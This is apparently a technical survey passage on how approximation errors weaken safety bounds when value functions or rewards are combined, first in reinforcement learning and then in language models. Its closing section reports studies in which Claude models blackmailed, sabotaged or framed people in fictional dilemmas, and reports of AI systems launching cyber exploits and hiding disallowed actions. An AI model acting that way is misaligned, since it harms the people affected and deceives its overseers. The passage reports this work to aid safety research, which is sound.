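Most theorems about composed values assume that the agent knows the true values, or close approximations of them, everywhere. In a small grid, an algorithm can store a separate number for each state and action and try every action in every state until the numbers settle. A robot with a camera rarely sees the same image twice, so engineers train a neural network to estimate values for states it was not trained on. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, it can generalise, but an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

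### The largest error and the average error

The GPI theorem of Barreto and colleagues allows for errors of up to ε in the value estimates, but the agent may then earn up to 2ε/(1−γ) less reward than its best stored policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that is 20, which is more than the 7.1 earned by the best route to the first goal.

Here ε is the largest error over all states and actions. Training reduces the average squared error on a sample of experience, which doesn't control ε. Suppose a network is exactly right in 9,999 states out of 10,000 and wrong by 10 in the last one. Its average error is only 0.001, but ε is 10 and the theorem's bound on the loss is 2,000.

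An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value tends to move toward states whose values are overestimated, so approximation errors matter more than they would if the agent encountered them only by chance.

### Why a maximum favours overestimates

If ten actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. With a hundred actions, the average excess is about 2.5 standard deviations. GPI takes its maximum over every action under every stored policy, so a larger library gives it more chances to pick an overestimate.

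The effect is severe when harm is rare. Suppose a robot pursues goal B with a hazard penalty of 1,000 and can take either the long route, worth 40, or one of ten shortcuts, each identical to the short route, with a true value of −29. The robot has estimated the value of each shortcut from 20 runs, each with a 10% chance of an accident. The probability that a shortcut has no accidents in its 20 runs is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and the robot would then estimate its value at 80. With ten shortcuts, there is a 73% chance that this happens for at least one. The robot then takes that shortcut, although its estimates are right on average.

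An agent that is still learning corrects such a mistake after the mistake causes an accident, but a zero-shot agent acts on fixed estimates, so it repeats the mistake on every run.

### Three sources of error

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the loss of a zero-shot agent into separate parts. For successor features with GPI, the agent's value on a new reward $r$ falls short of the best possible value by at most

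$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_i\lVert w-w_i\rVert + \delta_r + \lVert w\rVert\,\delta_\psi\Big)$$

The first two terms also appear in the earlier GPI bounds. Di Ventura and colleagues use *inference error* for the performance lost by storing too few policies, and *reward error*, $\delta_r$, for the largest one-step gap between the true reward and the weighted sum $\phi\cdot w$. The last term contains $\delta_\psi$, the largest error in the learned successor features.

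(The paper's appendix prints the last term without the factor 2/(1−γ), which can't be right. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one earning 0.1 at each step and the other nothing, and the stored policy always presses the first. With γ = 0.99, pressing the first button is worth 10. Pressing the second once and then following the stored policy is worth 9.9. Errors slightly above 0.05 reverse the order, and the agent then presses the wrong button forever, which costs it 10.)

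Reducing one error can increase another. Di Ventura and colleagues computed all the terms in a deterministic four-room grid with 104 states, using blocks of the grid as features. Smaller blocks reduced the reward error to zero but increased the inference error, because a fixed number of stored policies had to cover more possible goals. An alternative is to train a single network to predict successor features for the best policy under any weights. This removes the inference error, but the network has more to learn and makes larger approximation errors. The total error was similar for all the methods.

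### When harm is missing from the features

The reward error matters especially for safety because the features may not distinguish hazardous steps from safe ones. Suppose the robot in the two-route example has only two features, one that counts steps and one that marks arrival at the goal. The step into the hazard then has the same features as any other step that doesn't reach the goal, so every choice of weights gives them the same reward.

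The designers might still label the hazard with a penalty of 100 and let regression find the weights. If one in a hundred of the steps that don't reach the goal enters the hazard, the best fit spreads the penalty evenly over these steps, at 1 each. For the first goal, the weights change from (−1, 10) to (−2, 11). The apparent value of the short route falls from 7.1 to 6.1, and that of the long route from 4 to −1. The robot now has more reason to take the short route, because the fitted penalty depends on the number of steps rather than on entering the hazard.

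Designers who choose features by hand can check for this. When a network discovers its own features, nobody knows in advance which distinctions it will keep. Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, calculate what an agent loses by keeping only $k$ features. They consider how each action changes the agent's future visits under one reference policy, and break this influence into independent patterns with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ Keeping the $k$ strongest patterns is optimal in two senses. For random rewards, it gives the smallest possible average squared error,

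$$\frac1m\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^2\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2$$

where $m$ is the number of state–action pairs that the agent can reach. For the least favourable reward, it gives the smallest possible squared error, which is $(\gamma/(1-\gamma))^2\,\sigma_{k+1}^2$.

The worst-case error can be much larger than the typical error. With γ = 0.99 and 10,000 pairs, discarding one pattern of strength 0.1 causes a typical error of about 0.1 and a worst-case error of about 10. Even the worst-case error gives little weight to rare hazards, because the theorem weights both rewards and errors by how often the reference policy visits each state. A penalty of 100 in a state that accounts for one visit in a million counts as a reward of size 0.1, so a representation can be optimal under this weighting and still omit the hazard.

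### Learning features and task descriptions together

In *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard*, Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues (2023) study an agent whose networks learn the features, the successor features and the weights that represent each task all at once. The agent sees a simulated 3D playroom through a camera, has 46 actions and trains on 32 tasks, such as finding an object or placing one object near another. Their bound contains the same three errors but multiplies the reward error by a further (2−γ)/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 this factor is 101, so Di Ventura and colleagues' bound is about a hundred times tighter in this term.

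The features keep growing during training, so the targets for the successor features keep changing. When networks predicted a single number for each successor feature, their errors oscillated. Carvalho and colleagues instead have the network predict probabilities for a range of possible values, which made learning steadier. The task weights can also collapse until they all point in nearly the same direction, so the network can't distinguish the tasks. Stopping certain training signals from reaching the weights prevents this.

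They also fix the length of every weight vector at 1, because the bound multiplies $\delta_\psi$ by that length. Making a vector longer without changing its direction can't change which stored policy scores highest, so the improvement they saw presumably comes from steadier training.

Their most worrying result for safety is a failure on tasks the agent already knew. A version that predicted single numbers performed its training tasks perfectly when it used the right policy for each, but terribly when GPI had to choose among the same policies. Testing each stored policy separately would not have revealed this failure.

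For new tasks, the full method trains an additional policy that selects which known tasks to combine at each moment, so it isn't zero-shot. On tasks that required two or three placements, the method learned with over 100 million fewer frames of experience than the alternatives. No method did well with four placements. The additional policy can only switch each known task on or off, so it can select several tasks at once but can't directly specify the opposite of one, as an instruction to keep away from something would require.

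### One representation for every reward

*Forward-backward representations* don't require choosing features for rewards. They start from the *successor measure*, which is the expected discounted number of visits the agent makes to each future state $s^+$. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of each state's reward times its expected discounted visits.

A network can't store this number for every pair of states, so it learns two lists of $d$ numbers whose product approximates it. The forward list $F(s,a,z)$ describes where the agent will go from state $s$ after action $a$, and the backward list $B(s^+)$ describes how an agent arrives at $s^+$. The code $z$ selects one policy from a large family. If ρ is the distribution of states in the training data, the expected visits relative to ρ are $F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s^+)$. When a user supplies a reward $r$, the agent computes

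$$z = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[r(s)\,B(s)\right]$$

and the value of an action under policy $z$ is then

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s^+\sim\rho}\left[F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s^+)\,r(s^+)\right] = F(s,a,z)\cdot z$$

During training, the policy for each $z$ learns to take the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. It therefore takes the best action according to its own value function, which is the condition for an optimal policy. With exact lists, the agent needs only $z$ to follow an optimal policy for any bounded reward.

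The code for a sum of rewards is the sum of their codes, so designers can compute the code for the safety penalty in advance, from as much data as they like, and add it to the code for each user's goal. The summed code selects the best policy for the combined reward, so the agent avoids the mistake with the two doors. But the reward for goal B still outweighs a penalty of 100.

Exact lists may need as many numbers as there are states. With fewer, the product $F\cdot B$ misses part of the successor measure, which Di Ventura and colleagues count as inference error. In their grid, this was the largest error for forward-backward representations, though it shrank as the list length $d$ grew. The method has no separate reward error, but it can still miss rare hazards. If the backward list is nearly the same for a hazard and the floor beside it, no choice of reward can separate the two.

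### Finding the right policy for a reward

Many agents estimate $z$ from a sample of states with known rewards, usually by least squares. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that if most states have low rewards, least squares fits those well but can badly misjudge the few high-reward states that matter. (A behavioral foundation model is an agent trained in advance to serve many rewards.) The paper's method starts from the least-squares estimate and adjusts it so that the reconstructed rewards of high-reward states rise above those of the rest.

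The loss is provably at most the largest error in the reconstructed reward multiplied by the absolute difference between the two policies' discounted state visits, summed over all states. This sum is never more than 2/(1−γ), so the bound is at least as tight as the usual one. It also shows that errors in the reward cause no loss if the two policies have the same discounted visits to each state.

In the experiments, these agents fell well short of serving every reward. On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, averaged over five kinds of representation, least squares succeeded in 28.7% of attempts and the new method in 35.1%. The best combination reached 45.3%. On 45 movement tasks for a simulated humanoid, the new method raised returns from 50% of an expert's to 65%, and to 70% when it started from a better estimate. More features didn't necessarily help. In one maze, least squares succeeded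 74% of the time with 50 features and 9% with 500, while the new method stayed between 80% and 88%.

The method protects rare high-reward states but not rare hazards, because it places hazards in the same low-reward group as ordinary states and provides no incentive to separate the two. A version for safety could treat hazards as a third group, but it would need examples of them. Tu and colleagues used 10,000 labelled samples for most tasks. If a hazard accounts for one in 10,000 states in the data, there is a 37% chance that a set of that size contains no examples of it.

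*Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) describes a related problem with rewards that are zero in more than 99% of transitions. Least squares gives a weight to every feature, including irrelevant ones that happen to correlate with the few non-zero rewards. This flattens the difference between the goal and its surroundings. A penalty confined to a few hazardous states is just as sparse, so least squares could flatten it too.

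Sometimes no labelled sample exists, for instance because the reward is a user's direct feedback. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that the agent try out its own policies to discover the reward. Its method is inspired by Upper Confidence Bound, a rule that favours options that might turn out to be good. That is the wrong way to treat a possible hazard, so designers would have to supply the safety penalty themselves.

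### Missing data, hidden states and changed worlds

Agents of this kind usually learn from a fixed dataset of recorded experience. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) shows that forward-backward models overestimate the value of actions missing from that dataset. In a maze, the predicted values rose as the dataset's size and quality fell, while the policies earned little reward. In another test, Jeen removed every leftward move from the data. The ordinary model failed to reach either of two targets, but a conservative version that lowers the predicted value of unrecorded actions reached both. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the same risk of extrapolation error.

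Careful operators produce recordings with few or no dangerous actions. If nobody in the recordings ever drove at a wall, the network has to extrapolate the value of doing so, and taking the maximum over actions favours overestimates. Conservative value estimates push the agent back towards what the operators did.

The theorems also assume that the agent observes the full state. Jeen added noise to the model's observations and found that noise in the backward part made the model misidentify the task, while noise in the forward part made it misidentify the current state. Giving the model a memory of recent observations helped.

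An agent can perform poorly when its environment changes, even if it has trained in many environments. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained a forward-backward model on grids with doors in different places. The model averaged the futures from its training layouts and produced a policy that was poor in every layout, including those from training. If a hazard were on the left in half of the layouts and on the right in the others, such a model would assign half the risk to each side.

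Their remedy is a second network that infers the hidden layout from a short stretch of experience and passes this to the model. Average returns were up to twice those of earlier methods, in new worlds as well as familiar ones. They prove that the expected loss is at most

$$\frac{3R}{1-\gamma}\,(\varepsilon_k + \Delta)$$

where $R$ is the largest reward, $\varepsilon_k$ the worst approximation error over the $k$ training worlds and Δ the error from limited data. The first error can only grow as designers add worlds, although the extra data may reduce the second. The bound covers an average over starting states and actions, all of which must be of kinds that the training data contain. The agent also needs an exploratory policy to collect the short stretch of experience, and nothing makes that exploration safe.

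*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that the ordinary models adapt to new rewards in a fixed environment but fail across environments.

### Few of these tests measure harm

Carvalho, Tu, Jeen, Bobrin and their colleagues report task scores, such as success rates or returns, for these methods. An agent that fails by standing still can get the same score as one that fails by hitting somebody. The results therefore show that the approximation errors are large enough to matter, but not how often they cause harm.

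Girstl and colleagues keep cost separate from reward and propose two measures that count goals reached safely. A single number makes methods easy to compare, but it may not show whether the remaining attempts ended in harm or only in delay.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that errors in approximation or sampling can push expected harm over the limit even in methods that set one explicitly. In Safety Gym, simple Lagrangian methods kept to their limits more consistently than constrained policy optimisation, even though the latter was inspired by a theorem about respecting the limit at every update.

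### How errors pass through combinations

Suppose an agent combines learned values, each wrong by at most ε. The largest possible error of the result depends on the operation:

| Operation | Largest error of the result |
|---|---|
| Minimum ("and") or maximum ("or") | ε |
| Average | ε |
| "Not", as a reflection of three value functions | 3ε |
| Reward minus λ times harm | (1 + λ)ε |

For the parcel robot, the task "delivered and outside the zone" gives final state 1 a value of 2 and the runner-up, which lies inside the zone, a value of −2. If the robot learns "outside" directly, it chooses correctly as long as ε is below 2. If it computes "outside" as "not inside", it can enter the zone when ε is just above 0.67. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's method, which looks up values from two functions, avoids the reflection and keeps the limit at 2.

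The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. A maximum over noisy estimates tends to be too high, and a minimum tends to be too low. Taking the lower of a task value and a safety value is therefore cautious, but the agent then takes a maximum over all actions and final states, which favours overestimates. Negation also reverses the sign of an error. If a network was trained on few runs that end inside the zone and undervalues them for the task "inside", the reflection overvalues them for "outside".

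### What checks after training can establish

Engineers can test the finished agent instead of relying on ε. If a policy completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million runs without a failure. Either result applies only to the policy, the world and the distribution of starting states used in the test.

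New goals make this harder, because each one may produce a new policy. If engineers drew a fresh goal for each run from a list of likely requests, 3,000 clean runs would limit only the average failure rate over the list, so one request in a thousand could still fail every time.

Formal verification can cover cases that tests miss. For a small world with known transition probabilities, a computer can calculate a policy's exact risk from every state. For a neural network, verification tools compute limits on its output over a whole region of inputs. Combined with a model of the world, these limits can prove that the agent never leaves a safe set. The proof applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate, and large networks take a great deal of computation to verify.

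A safety check applies to the widest range of goals when it doesn't depend on the reward. Suppose designers store 20 policies and test each in 6,000 runs without a failure. They can then be 95% confident that all 20 have a failure rate below 0.1%. If the agent picks one of these policies at the start of each run and follows it to the end, the same limit holds for every later goal, because the agent's failure rate can't exceed that of the worst policy. The agent can use any rule to pick the policy, as long as the choice doesn't depend on where the run starts. The world and the starting conditions must also stay the same as in testing.

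GPI loses this guarantee because it can switch policies during a run and take actions that none of them would take. A forward-backward model has a different policy for every code $z$, so designers can't test every policy individually. They would have to restrict the agent to a list of tested codes or place a verified filter between the model and the robot.

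## Language models: combining safety and task rewards

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Each action has only one possible outcome, because the token is added to the text. Much of the safety training for these models uses rewards. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to score responses as those people would, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A reward can also express a user's goal, such as writing code that passes its tests.

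### A formula for whole responses

A model that trains on scores alone soon finds odd texts that the scoring network overrates. Developers therefore penalise it for moving away from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this training. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

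where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the soft policy of entropy-regularised learning, with the whole response as a single action and β as the temperature. A run with only one action leaves no later choices for two objectives to disagree about, so their rewards combine exactly:

$$\pi_{\text{both}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r_{\text{safe}}+r_{\text{user}})/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{safe}}\,e^{r_{\text{user}}/\beta}$$

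A developer can therefore add a user's reward by training the safety-trained model further, with $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ as the new reference model and the same β. This second round doesn't need the safety reward. But if it uses the original model as its reference, the ideal result is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_{\text{user}}/\beta}$, which keeps nothing from the safety training.

### A bound on the odds of harm

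Suppose that the user's rewards for the possible responses to a prompt span at most $B$, from a lowest value $m$ to $m + B$. The user's reward multiplies the weight of an unsafe response by at most $e^{(m+B)/\beta}$ and that of a safe response by at least $e^{m/\beta}$. If $p$ is the probability of an unsafe response, then

$$\frac{p_{\text{both}}}{1-p_{\text{both}}} \le e^{B/\beta}\,\frac{p_{\text{safe}}}{1-p_{\text{safe}}}$$

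With $B$ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the odds of an unsafe response can rise from one in a million to about 2 in 100. They rise that much if the user's reward is 1 for every unsafe response and 0 for every safe one. If a user multiplies the rewards by 10, as in goal B, the factor is about $10^{43}$ and the bound is useless.

When the range of rewards is known, though, this theorem limits the chance of harm itself, which most of the bounds on composed values don't do. Developers can also choose the factor. To keep it at or below 10 with $B$ = 1, they need a β of at least 0.43. But the same factor also limits how much more likely the answers the user wants can become. With a factor of 10, an answer that the safety-trained model gives 1% of the time could rise to at most 9%.

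If the safety reward subtracts $S$ for every unsafe response and is otherwise zero, the final odds of an unsafe response are at most $e^{(B-S)/\beta}$ times those of the original model. As with a fixed penalty, $S$ has to be well above the user's range $B$, but here the risk changes gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. The effects of successive goals also compound. If each round of training uses the previous model as its reference, two rounds with $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ allow the odds to rise by a factor of nearly 500 million.

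The bound assumes exact optimisation, which no real training achieves. If the network's log-probability for every response is within $L$ of the ideal, the odds can be higher by a further factor of $e^{2L}$. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so errors of 0.01 on each of 500 tokens can give an $L$ of 5, which makes this factor $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

The reward must also be bounded, which developers can ensure by clipping it. Defining "unsafe" correctly is harder. The inequality holds for any set of responses, including the truly harmful ones, but the starting odds must be correct for that set. If the developers' tests overlook a kind of harm that occurs once in a thousand responses, multiplying its odds by 22,000 allows it in up to 96% of responses.

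### Picking the best of several responses

Developers can also apply a new reward without training. In *best-of-N* sampling, the model writes $N$ responses and a scoring rule picks one. The chosen response can be unsafe only if at least one of the $N$ responses is, so the probability of harm is at most $N$ times that of a single response. With $N$ = 16 and a model that is unsafe once in a million responses, the limit is 16 in a million. This limit holds for every user reward at any scale, even one that favours unsafe responses. The drawback is again that a desirable response can become at most $N$ times as likely.

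If the underlying model is less safe, the score can include a price for harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, set a limit on expected cost and calculate the price λ that meets it. The ideal policy is

$$\pi_\lambda \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$$

In the two-route example, even the right λ didn't determine the best policy. With the KL penalty, each λ has exactly one best policy, and that policy's expected cost never rises as λ increases. A simple search using responses to a small set of prompts can therefore find the λ at which the cost equals the limit. When a user brings a new reward, developers only have to repeat the search.

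The guarantee concerns an average over prompts, which means many harmless answers can offset a few dangerous ones. Chittepu and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated λ, but the bound is very loose. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the search covers values of λ up to 2, reducing one term of the bound to 0.1 requires about 670 billion sampled responses per prompt.

Best-of-N sampling only approximates the ideal policy, but it did well in tests on two models with 3 billion parameters. The average cost exceeded the limit when λ was below the calculated value and stayed within it when λ was higher. With one of the models, best-of-N at the calculated λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged, although a model fine-tuned under a cost limit did better. These results depend on which model scores the responses.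 Scores from two specialised networks changed clearly with λ, while those from GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, against 0.13 for the specialised networks), so it may have been rating overall quality both times.

### Why single tokens need values of the future

A model has to choose its first token before the rest of the response exists. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give the exact rule for doing so:

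$$\pi(y_h|x,y_{1:h-1}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h|x,y_{1:h-1})\,V(x,y_{1:h}), \qquad V(x,y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\middle|\,y_{1:h}\right]$$

The value $V$ is the average of the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. There are too many to list, so developers usually train a network to estimate $V$.

A value learned for safety and another learned for the user's goal generally can't be combined exactly when a response is unfinished. For whole responses, adding rewards means multiplying their factors. An unfinished response requires averaging over its possible completions, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Suppose somebody asks how to get into a locked flat. The reference model opens with "Here's how" or "First, call" equally often. After "Here's how", it gives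 lock-picking instructions half the time and a vague remark the other half. After "First, call", it always recommends a locksmith.

| Response | User factor | Safety factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Here's how", lock-picking | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| "Here's how", vague remark | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "First, call", locksmith | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The correct values are 1 for "Here's how" and 5 for "First, call", so the model should choose "Here's how" one time in six and give lock-picking instructions 8% of the time. The separately learned values of "Here's how" are 50.5 for the user and 0.505 for safety, and their product is 25.5. A model that multiplies them chooses this opening 84% of the time and gives the instructions 42% of the time. The agent with the two doors made the same mistake. The user value comes mostly from the lock-picking instructions and the safety value mostly from the vague remark,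 but the model can write only one of them.

Even the right kind of value can lead to the wrong distribution of responses if a network learns it imperfectly. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε after one particular token and otherwise perfect. The error in the distribution of $H$-token responses then grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it is large, so a 1% error in the estimate becomes serious at around ten thousand tokens.

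They fix this by letting the model delete tokens as well as add them, so it can undo a poor early choice. At each step, the text either stays the same or changes at random by one token, and the estimated values set the odds of adding a token versus deleting the last one. They prove that the distribution of finished responses comes as close as desired to the ideal one if every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value and the exact reward of a finished response is known. If the distance between the two distributions is at most δ, the probability of harm exceeds the ideal one by at most δ, so this method can extend the odds bound to token-by-token writing.

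The computation is heavy because the number of steps grows with the cube of the response's length, or with its square in an improved version. Under the weaker assumption that the estimates are good on average, Rohatgi and colleagues prove only that typical responses of the ideal model don't become too rare, which doesn't limit how common unsafe responses can be. In their experiments, on tasks such as balanced brackets and Python test cases, the method produced more accurate distributions than ordinary token-by-token guidance in most comparisons, but they did not test safety.

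### Enforcing a safety budget

A stricter approach limits the safety cost of each response rather than the average cost. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives each response a safety budget and includes the remaining budget in the state. A response that uses up its budget incurs an infinite penalty. Any nonzero chance of this penalty makes the expected cost infinite, so if the optimal policy has a finite expected cost, it must stay within the budget with probability 1. The argument works for user rewards of any finite size.

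The algorithm used in the experiments replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one, uses a network to predict whether the budget will last, and compares only a limited number of continuations. With Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget. About one in eleven did not, which falls short of the "almost surely" in the paper's title. With Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, all responses stayed within the budget. A second learned network measures the cost, so even a perfect result would be only as reliable as that network's measurement of harm.

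*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) addresses the case where an outside organisation can't see inside the model. It treats the balance between safety and helpfulness as a two-player game and solves the game with a linear programme each time the model answers.

### Mixing the predictions of several models

Developers who have one model trained for safety and another for the user's goal can combine them. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, raise each model's probabilities to a power $w_i$ and multiply the results, where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. When applied to the probabilities of whole responses, this gives the optimal policy for the weighted average of the rewards.

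Averaging the rewards weakens the safety reward. If safety training made every unsafe response 100,000 times rarer relative to the safe ones, a weight of ½ makes them only about 300 times rarer, before the user's reward has any effect. The full sum of the rewards corresponds to $\pi_{\text{safe}}\,\pi_{\text{user}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with weights of 1 for each trained model and −1 for the reference model. In practice, the method combines predictions token by token, so the error in the locked-flat example can occur here too. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working at this level may reduce performance. They bound the reward lost when the individual models are imperfect, but they do not bound the harm.

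One test combined a coding model, a safety model and a general-purpose model. With most of the weight on the coding model, the toxicity score fell from 5 to 0.58 and the coding score rose from 41.7 to 45.1. With equal weights, toxicity fell almost to zero, but the coding score dropped to 22, below that of any of the three models alone. The same method can also use a safety-trained model to build an unsafe one. With a weight of −4 on a safety-trained model and 5 on a helpful one, the combination gave enthusiastic advice on arson.

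### What survives further training

Developers more often combine objectives by training one network on each in turn, and the odds bound rarely applies to this method. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples has no penalty for diverging from the safety-trained model, so there is no β to put into the formula. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one task can change its responses to unrelated ones. Experiments are needed to determine how safety behaviour carries over to new situations and whether it lasts.

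In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the first of these questions with Claude, Anthropic's language model. They used fictional dilemmas in which the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to 3%.

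Training on conversations in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, and used about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also led to better behaviour in a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained directly on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Its low blackmail rate was therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in other situations.

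Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem to gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without software tools. That training was enough for chatbots but not for agents that act on their own. The same problem can arise whenever users find a new use for a model. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey's team, which studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, now investigates the causes of such behaviour and wants to predict how training will shape a model's alignment.

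The evidence on whether safety behaviour lasts is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmlessness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would persist under a user's reward.

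OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less stable effect. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Training on documents about aligned AIs made little difference in realistic chat and agent tests. This is probably the more relevant warning, because training for reasoning is closer to a new user goal than training for harmlessness. However, it comes from one model and one set of documents. Neither experiment measures how much safety behaviour a model loses when a user trains it on an ordinary task such as coding.

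The order of training also matters, which it wouldn't if training simply added rewards. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical safety fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about their intended behaviour.

Developers can also add the safety training last. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise further training against ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced each failure while largely preserving the model's abilities, and the improvement extended to a test the agents had not used. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers. But each agent worked on one failure at a time, so the experiment does not show whether the methods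 for all ten failures would still work if developers applied them to the same model.
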